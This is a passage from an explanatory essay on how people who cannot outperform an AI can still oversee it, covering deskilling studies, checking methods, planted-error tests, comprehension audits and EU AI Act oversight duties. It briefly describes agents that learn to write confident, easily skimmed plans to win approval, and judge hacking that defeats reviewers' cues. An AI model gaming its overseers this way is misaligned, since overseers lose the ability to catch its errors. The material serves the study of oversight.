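The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group showed a lasting gain or loss. The study could have missed a modest change, especially because three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect, because those doctors were still using AI on other days.

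Neither study included beginners. The closest thing to a direct test of never-skilling in doctors is *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which suggests the opposite effect. Three doctors learned colonoscopy with AI and three without, each completing at least 500 supervised examinations. In their next 1,000 examinations without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others.

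The confidence interval for this difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on a sample of 6,000 patients, but only six doctors had received the training being compared. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one unusually good doctor could account for much of the gap. Still, the result is plausible, because the AI only draws a box around a suspicious spot, and the trainee must still steer the camera, look at the spot and decide what it is. She also gets immediate feedback on what she overlooked, much as she would from a colleague watching the same screen.

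A program that writes out a diagnosis leaves a trainee much less to do. No study appears to directly measure never-skilling in doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Quinn describes Ke and colleagues' argument as theoretical, with early support from outside medicine. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise say that the evidence on deskilling and never-skilling comes largely from conceptual arguments, simulations and observations at a single point in time.

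### What students learn when AI does the work

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on learning more directly, in a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot that answered any question, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and the rest without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the unrestricted group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The hint-giving version caused no such loss. Osano calls the trial a direct example of AI improving performance while harming learning, but wants it repeated because it covered one school subject over a short period.

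In an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among software engineers. Participants used a programming library that was new to them, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on it. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the work significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer most needs. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), participants who stayed engaged with the problem tended to keep their learning, while those who delegated it to the assistant did not. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may have come from the people rather than from how they used it.

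Some students who program with AI remember little of the code they submit. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who programmed with ChatGPT and 26 who worked without AI. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the other group. When asked again later, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

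Learning with AI can also go well. In a trial with 211 American college students, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant while studying raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Students who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it. This comparison, too, is between students who chose for themselves how to use the AI.

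Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence for Stanford University in November 2026. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for testing cause and effect. AI appeared to help learning more when students used it to understand new material than when it produced work for them, although neither use helped consistently. The studies do not yet show whether any gains last beyond the short term.

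One study in the review compared written mathematics problems, which students on an online platform could easily copy into ChatGPT, with problems that included graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the written problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on written problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. This is what we would expect if AI had replaced some of their practice.

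Teachers and employers can't see this loss in the finished work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of having AI do their practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern didn't hold among those on the rosters of elite contests. One explanation is that contests held without AI select for people who use it to practise rather than have it do the work. The study is correlational, so it can't establish that AI use caused the difference. It does illustrate how two people could submit equally good programs but differ greatly in their ability to oversee AI on the next one.

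### Checks that a student can learn separately

Losing the ability to do a task matters less if people can learn to check the results without that ability. Osano argues that whether they can depends on the kind of check available. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort, without reconstructing the work that led to it. When no such check exists, judging the answer takes nearly all the competence needed to produce it, and sometimes more.

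Osano's example of a bounded check uses eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector by its matrix (a square table of numbers) changes only its length or reverses it, and the factor by which it is stretched is the eigenvalue. Suppose an AI reports that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 3. A student multiplies each row by the vector:

- 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
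- 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

The result is (1, −1), but an eigenvalue of 3 would have given (3, −3). So the AI is wrong, and the correct eigenvalue for this vector is 1.

Osano says in one passage that a student who could not have produced a result can still confirm it, but in another that a student who can't construct eigenvectors can't run the check. The arithmetic supports the first claim, because the student needs to know what an eigenvector is and how to multiply, but not how to find one.

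The other example is a lake with a fishery, whose managers want to know how many fish they can catch each year without wiping out the stock. A standard model says that the stock P changes at the rate

rP(1 − P/K) − H,

where r is the growth rate, K is the largest stock the lake can support and H is the yearly catch. Growth is fastest when the stock is half of K, so the largest catch it can replace is rK/4. If r is 0.4 and K is 10,000 tonnes, that is 1,000 tonnes a year.

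An AI that answers "1,000 tonnes" has done the maths correctly, and a student who puts the number back into the formula will find that it balances. But if the true growth rate is 0.36, the stock can never replace more than 900 tonnes a year, and a catch of 1,000 will eventually wipe it out. Even if 0.4 is right, one bad year could push the stock below the level at which it recovers. A sensible answer would be a range with a safety margin. Osano argues that only a student who has worked through the model can see that the AI's figure leaves no margin against collapse.

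That conclusion is too strong. A course could teach people to ask what happens if each uncertain number is 10% lower, and an AI could run the calculation. Someone who had never solved the equation would then discover the danger. But she would not learn from this check that the whole model is wrong for a fish that takes years to mature, because recognizing that requires knowing something about the fish. People can therefore learn some checks for open-ended work without learning to do the work themselves, but those checks may not cover the error that matters.

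Even students who have done some of the work can be poor judges of it. Osano cites research in which undergraduates often misjudged whether a proof was valid, relying on its format and symbols instead of its logic. Osano also accepts that the central claim, that people must do a kind of work before they can judge it, is unproven and might only reflect how universities have always taught mathematics.

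### Is working without AI the right test?

Nearly all these studies test people after taking the AI away, which may be the wrong test for people who will always have it. A student who forgets how her code works can ask an AI to explain it, and a doctor whose unaided detection rate has fallen may never again work unaided. Budzyń and colleagues also cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. The trials may overstate that gain if their doctors looked less carefully when the AI was off, but patients may still be better off with AI.

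Xu, Zhang and colleagues call the hopeful version of this change "restructuring", in which a doctor's main skill moves from memorising facts to validating the AI's output and fitting it to the patient. Calculators are a precedent. They made people worse at mental arithmetic without causing the general collapse in mathematical ability that critics had feared. Osano replies that calculators were reliable and could do only a narrow part of the work, so students still had to learn the rest. AI can attempt all of the work, and its mistakes are hard for a novice to recognise.

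The reply also depends on people who do well with AI noticing when it fails. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
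|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, so an employer who measured performance with a nearly perfect AI could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered. However, the suggestions were wrong far more often than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. Experience also includes more than practice at reading scans. For example, experienced readers have learned how earlier cases turned out. The experiment therefore supports the view that people need competence to check AI, but it does not show that they must acquire it by working without AI.

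The two sides would also choose different tests. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) proposes measuring how well doctors later perform without the AI. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also expect harm to show up as doctors catching fewer deliberately wrong AI suggestions. For oversight, catching errors is the better measure, as long as the test also counts how often doctors reject correct suggestions. Performance without AI matters during an outage, and otherwise only if it predicts how well doctors check the AI's suggestions.

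An experiment could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning trainees to three groups. The first would learn to do the work without AI before using it, the second would use AI from the first day, and the third would use AI from the first day but also practise checking its work. Years later, all three groups would review the same AI outputs, some right and some wrong, with all the AI tools they would normally have at work. They would also take a test without AI.

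If the groups that had always used AI caught as many errors as the first group and rejected no more correct outputs, their lower scores without AI would not matter for oversight. If they did worse even with all their tools, that would strongly support the view that people must learn to do the work in order to check it. Osano's distinction predicts that the third group would match the first on bounded checks but fall behind on open-ended work.

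The experiment would need far more trainees than Orzeszko's six. Suppose each person reviews 20 wrong outputs, and results from the same person are slightly correlated (0.1). The researchers would then need about 56 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that catches 60% of the errors and one that catches 50%. They would also need an answer key for the open-ended cases, and errors that AI actually makes, since planted ones may be easier to find. If they wait too long, they may also struggle to recruit trainees willing to work without AI for years.

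## Proposals for training and testing evaluators who depend on AI

An experiment like that would take years, and employers already have to decide what to teach the people who will check AI systems. If those people will never outperform the systems they check, their training needs a goal other than mastering the work.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work with practitioners and judge what they say. For example, the manager of a telescope project may be unable to build a mirror but still notice that an engineer's plan leaves no time to test it.

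Collins tried this on himself. He had spent about thirty years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, but had never done their research. In a 2006 test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field. Nine specialists read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins.

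The test shows that someone can learn to talk like a specialist without being able to do a specialist's work. It is weaker evidence that such a person can check that work, because nobody asked Collins to find the fault in a paper. Language models can also sound like physicists, even when they are wrong. Collins learned from people who could do the research, and he and Evans think interactional expertise depends on talking with such people. A trainee who can only talk to the AI she will later oversee may pick up its mistakes along with its vocabulary.

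Someone who has never outperformed the AI can still realistically aim for interactional expertise. Whether she has enough of it to oversee the AI depends on how many errors she catches, which a conversation with her won't show.

### Practice without AI first

Doctors could still learn to do clinical work themselves before they check an AI's. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping AI tools from trainees until they have basic clinical competence. Qualified doctors would then handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and hospitals would use the results as a baseline to notice when a doctor or the AI gets worse. Doctors would also rehearse cases in which the AI fails and work through unannounced periods without it.

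Ong and colleagues, whose team includes airline safety staff, model their proposal on aviation. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and airlines encourage them to fly by hand when the weather is good or the workload is low. Even so, in 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle they had set wrongly, and the plane became too slow to stay in the air. Ong and colleagues point out that hardly anyone measures doctors' performance after their final exams. The British screening programme for diabetic eye disease is an exception, as it regularly tests the people who grade its images.

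The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Flying has become much safer, but for many reasons, and the few studies of trainees who learn with AI have mixed results. The comparison with pilots also doesn't fit evaluators who have never outperformed the AI. A pilot can still land the plane without the autopilot, whereas the patient gets a worse diagnosis if a doctor switches off an AI that diagnoses better than the doctor does.

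Unaided practice may still give an evaluator her own opinion to compare with the AI's, and some experience of how cases turn out. A hospital could limit the harm to patients by running the AI after she has recorded her answer. Ong and colleagues don't say how much competence is enough, and meeting a threshold based on unaided work wouldn't show whether she can catch the AI's errors.

### Planted errors

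Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then shows the screener whether she spotted it. The airport can mark her answer without opening the bag because it knows which image the software inserted.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output to test the person overseeing it. If the overseer missed the errors, her employer could give her a break, move her to another task or retrain her.

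Suppose an organisation plants 50 errors over several months and a reviewer catches 35. Her catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take about 320 planted errors. The organisation also has to count how often she flags correct outputs. If she flags 70% of those as well, she is not distinguishing errors from correct outputs.

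An evaluator's catch rate on planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors she missed, a method software testers call error seeding. For example, she might catch 70% of the planted errors and find 14 real ones in the same work. If she catches real errors at the same rate, there were about 20 and she missed six. But real errors may be harder to spot. If she catches only 35% of them, there were about 40 and she missed 26, even though her score on the planted errors would be the same.

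Planting errors may also help an evaluator stay alert. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists as a problem that an auditor may see a stream of outputs that are nearly all fine. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and she reviews 20 a day, she will meet a real error about once in 50 working days. One planted error a day would give her something to find, though she might learn to recognise the planted ones by their style. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or a customer.

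Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know this have a reason to focus on spotting the planted items.

### Tests a week or two later

A planted-error test measures how well someone checks with the tools she has today. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a four-stage protocol, designed for fact-checking, to test what she has learned from using them. Epistemic transfer is the effect of earlier practice with AI on how well people later judge new claims without it.

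1. Participants judge some claims without AI.
2. Researchers randomly assign them to four kinds of practice. One group sees the AI's verdict straight away. Another sees the evidence and has to commit to a judgment before seeing the verdict. A third checks claims without AI, and the last does something unrelated.
3. The two AI groups judge more claims, with chance deciding whether they have the AI's help.
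4. After a week or two, everyone judges claims they have never seen, without AI.

The epistemic transfer effect is the difference between groups at stage 4, and the tool-removal cost is the difference the AI's help makes at stage 3.

In Trattner's invented example, people score 70% at stage 4 after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. At stage 3, the AI's help raised their scores by 20 points. Practising with AI therefore taught people something, but no more than practising without it. Trattner calls this "verification on loan" because the extra accuracy lasts only as long as people have the tool.

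Trattner studied 552 American adults judging health claims, 474 of whom returned after about eight days. In the return session, people who had seen the evidence first had no detectable advantage over those who had seen the answer first, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the two were equivalent. In the earlier session, the two groups' accuracy was 89% and 92% with the AI's help and 69% and 64% without it. But the claims with help always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the gap.

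The assistant in that study was always right, so the results can't show whether anyone would have caught an error. Trattner recommends mixing in wrong advice when this matters. A version for people who will always have AI would let them keep their assistant at stage 4 and use new claims, some of which the assistant gets wrong.

### Explaining the AI's work to an auditor

AI companies urgently need such tests because AI now writes most of their code, including code for building the next models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors regularly ask the responsible staff to explain what the AI has done.

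The auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model learns, and study it until they understand it themselves. They then call in the people responsible for something like an oral exam, with too little notice to cram. The exam lasts up to about 90 minutes, and staff can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

At least one person must thoroughly understand every important aspect of the design, the code and the research process. For the results, familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands.

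If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, so they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

Auditors need to examine only a sample. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability

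1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. But a company that passes 17 audits in a row could still have a failure rate of about 16%.

Bodkin and colleagues also counted human reviewers' comments in open-source AI projects, looking for signs that people are paying less attention to code. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Cleaner code or reviewers' reliance on AI to find problems could explain some of the fall.

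No company has tried comprehension audits yet, and auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. The proposal also assumes that staff and auditors can understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. If they are right, the audits would help now. But if AI later invents training methods that nobody can follow, honest auditors will fail all of them, and the company will have to stop using the methods or lower the standard.

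Asking a team to explain an experiment also tests interactional expertise, and it has the same gap as the test that Collins passed. The team could explain the experiment clearly without having noticed that it was flawed. Auditors could partly address this gap by adding a fault to a copy of the work and asking the team to find it.

### Approval fatigue

Even people who can spot a fault may not be looking for one. AI agents often ask for permission before they act, for example to delete a file, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests tends to stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if a company treats each approval as a success during training, its agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which will receive even less scrutiny.

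They collect remedies from research on automation and interface design, including these:

- The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- The agent completes a whole unit of work and presents the changes together.
- A program checks everything that doesn't need human judgment.
- Reviewers take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts.
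- The employer chooses reviewers who don't benefit from an approval and sets them no targets for volume.

Recording a view before seeing the AI's answer helps little if the reviewer is only guessing. Breaks and rotation should help any reviewer, even one who doesn't notice she is tired. But they only protect the ability she already has, so a well-rested reviewer will still approve a flawed plan if she lacks the skill to find the flaw.

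Mitchell and colleagues argue for these remedies without testing them, and acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. They also consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but reply that users only evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas they must authorise an agent's actions while a long plan is already under way.

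In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant helped 159 students with statistics, and each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

Late in the course, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether they were having any effect. The assistant had been updated only once based on their feedback.

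These tutors knew statistics, so the study can't show how people with less knowledge would have coped. But the missing feedback would matter more to someone who had never outperformed the AI. If she doesn't find out whether her interventions were right, she can't learn from them.

### What AISI wants to find out about human judges

AISI's agenda is a list of research questions about how to train a model to produce good outputs when the human judge, like this overseer, knows less than the model. The judge may have help from weaker AI systems, and developers use the judge's verdicts to train the model.

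Some of AISI's questions are about how to combine judges, for example by giving more weight to confident ones or letting them discuss a case first. Carro and colleagues have since found that weighted voting did better than discussion after AI debates. Other questions are about how a single judge should work. In theory, a judge should decide quickly when a case is very easy or very hard, because more thought would change little. AISI asks whether people do this when they judge AI outputs, and which questions they should put to the model.

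AISI also wants to know whether AI answers, or possibly a model's internal activity, contain anything like the cues that laypeople use to judge experts, such as tone or crispness. A cue in the answer itself could help someone who can't follow the substance, but judge hacking would probably make it useless once developers trained a model on her verdicts.

Another suggestion is to try prover-estimator debate with human participants, because so far it exists mainly as theory. All these experiments need an answer key. AISI assumes that every output has a quality that someone could know in principle, even if the judge can't see it.

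### What EU law requires

The European Union has written duties for overseers into law before researchers have settled these questions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit among the high-risk uses these duties cover.

The duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed their start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published.

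Article 14 requires the system's maker to supply it in a way that enables the overseer to do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The left column of the table summarises these things from the European Commission's *Article 14*.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Could someone do this who was never ahead? |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | She can learn its known limits, but may not recognise an unusual error |
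| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI | Yes, though awareness may not change what she does |
| Interpret the output correctly | Often, for example if she knows what a risk score means |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She can, but may have little basis for choosing when |
| Stop the system safely | Yes, if a safe state exists |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

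Article 26 doesn't define competence. Under the Act's preamble, overseers need the competence to fulfil their tasks properly, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy" (*Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, ai-act-law.eu). None of these passages requires a person to outperform the system, or even to be able to do its task.

The Act also has a general duty to promote AI literacy among staff. Its amended wording, quoted in *AI literacy* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, doesn't require organisations to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still separately requires a competent overseer.

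A person who has never outperformed an AI system could probably still meet the formal requirements for overseeing it under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, if she knows the system's limits, understands what its outputs mean and has the power to stop it. But Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee the system effectively, to prevent or minimise risks. If a test showed that she accepts wrong outputs as often as right ones, a certificate in AI literacy would hardly make her competent.

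The more sensible reading is that competence refers to the particular check. A bank employee who predicts defaults less accurately than the AI can still see that an applicant's income has an extra zero. She would be competent to check the data but not the prediction, which the bank would need to test some other way. No court has had to decide this, because the duties don't apply yet.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. The second check adds little if both people find the same faces hard to tell apart.

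### Errors that nobody understands yet

A bank would probably test an employee's competence by planting errors, but whoever plants an error has to understand it first. The same is true of simulated AI failures and auditors' questions. A test for people overseeing the Go program KataGo in 2021 would not have included the ring attack, because apparently nobody knew about it.

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the kinds of errors people understand and 10% of the rest. If the understood kinds make up 80% of the AI's errors, she catches 58% overall. If they make up 30%, she catches 28%. She scores 70% on planted errors in both cases, because those are all of the understood kinds. The second case may become more common as developers remove the errors they understand.

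Testers could train reviewers on some kinds of error and test them on others. A reviewer whose catch rate falls from 70% to 15% on unfamiliar kinds has mostly learned to recognise examples, while one whose rate falls only to 60% has learned something more general. The test is still limited to errors that the testers themselves understand.

Testers arguably need to know only that an output is wrong, and they can often find this out before anyone knows why. For example, a program crashes, a forecast fails, or a post-mortem contradicts a diagnosis. An organisation could store its AI's outputs until such results come in, then give reviewers a mix of right and wrong outputs, with their usual tools but without the outcomes. A reviewer who did well would have caught errors that nobody had yet explained.

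Before anyone understood the ring attack, researchers could have run such a test in Go by showing people positions from games that KataGo went on to lose and asking whether KataGo was really winning.

In most fields, outcomes are less clear than in Go, so testers would need many cases or a reliable later diagnosis. They can also test reviewers only on errors that have been discovered. If an AI underestimates the worst flood that a dam will face, the mistake may not show for fifty years.
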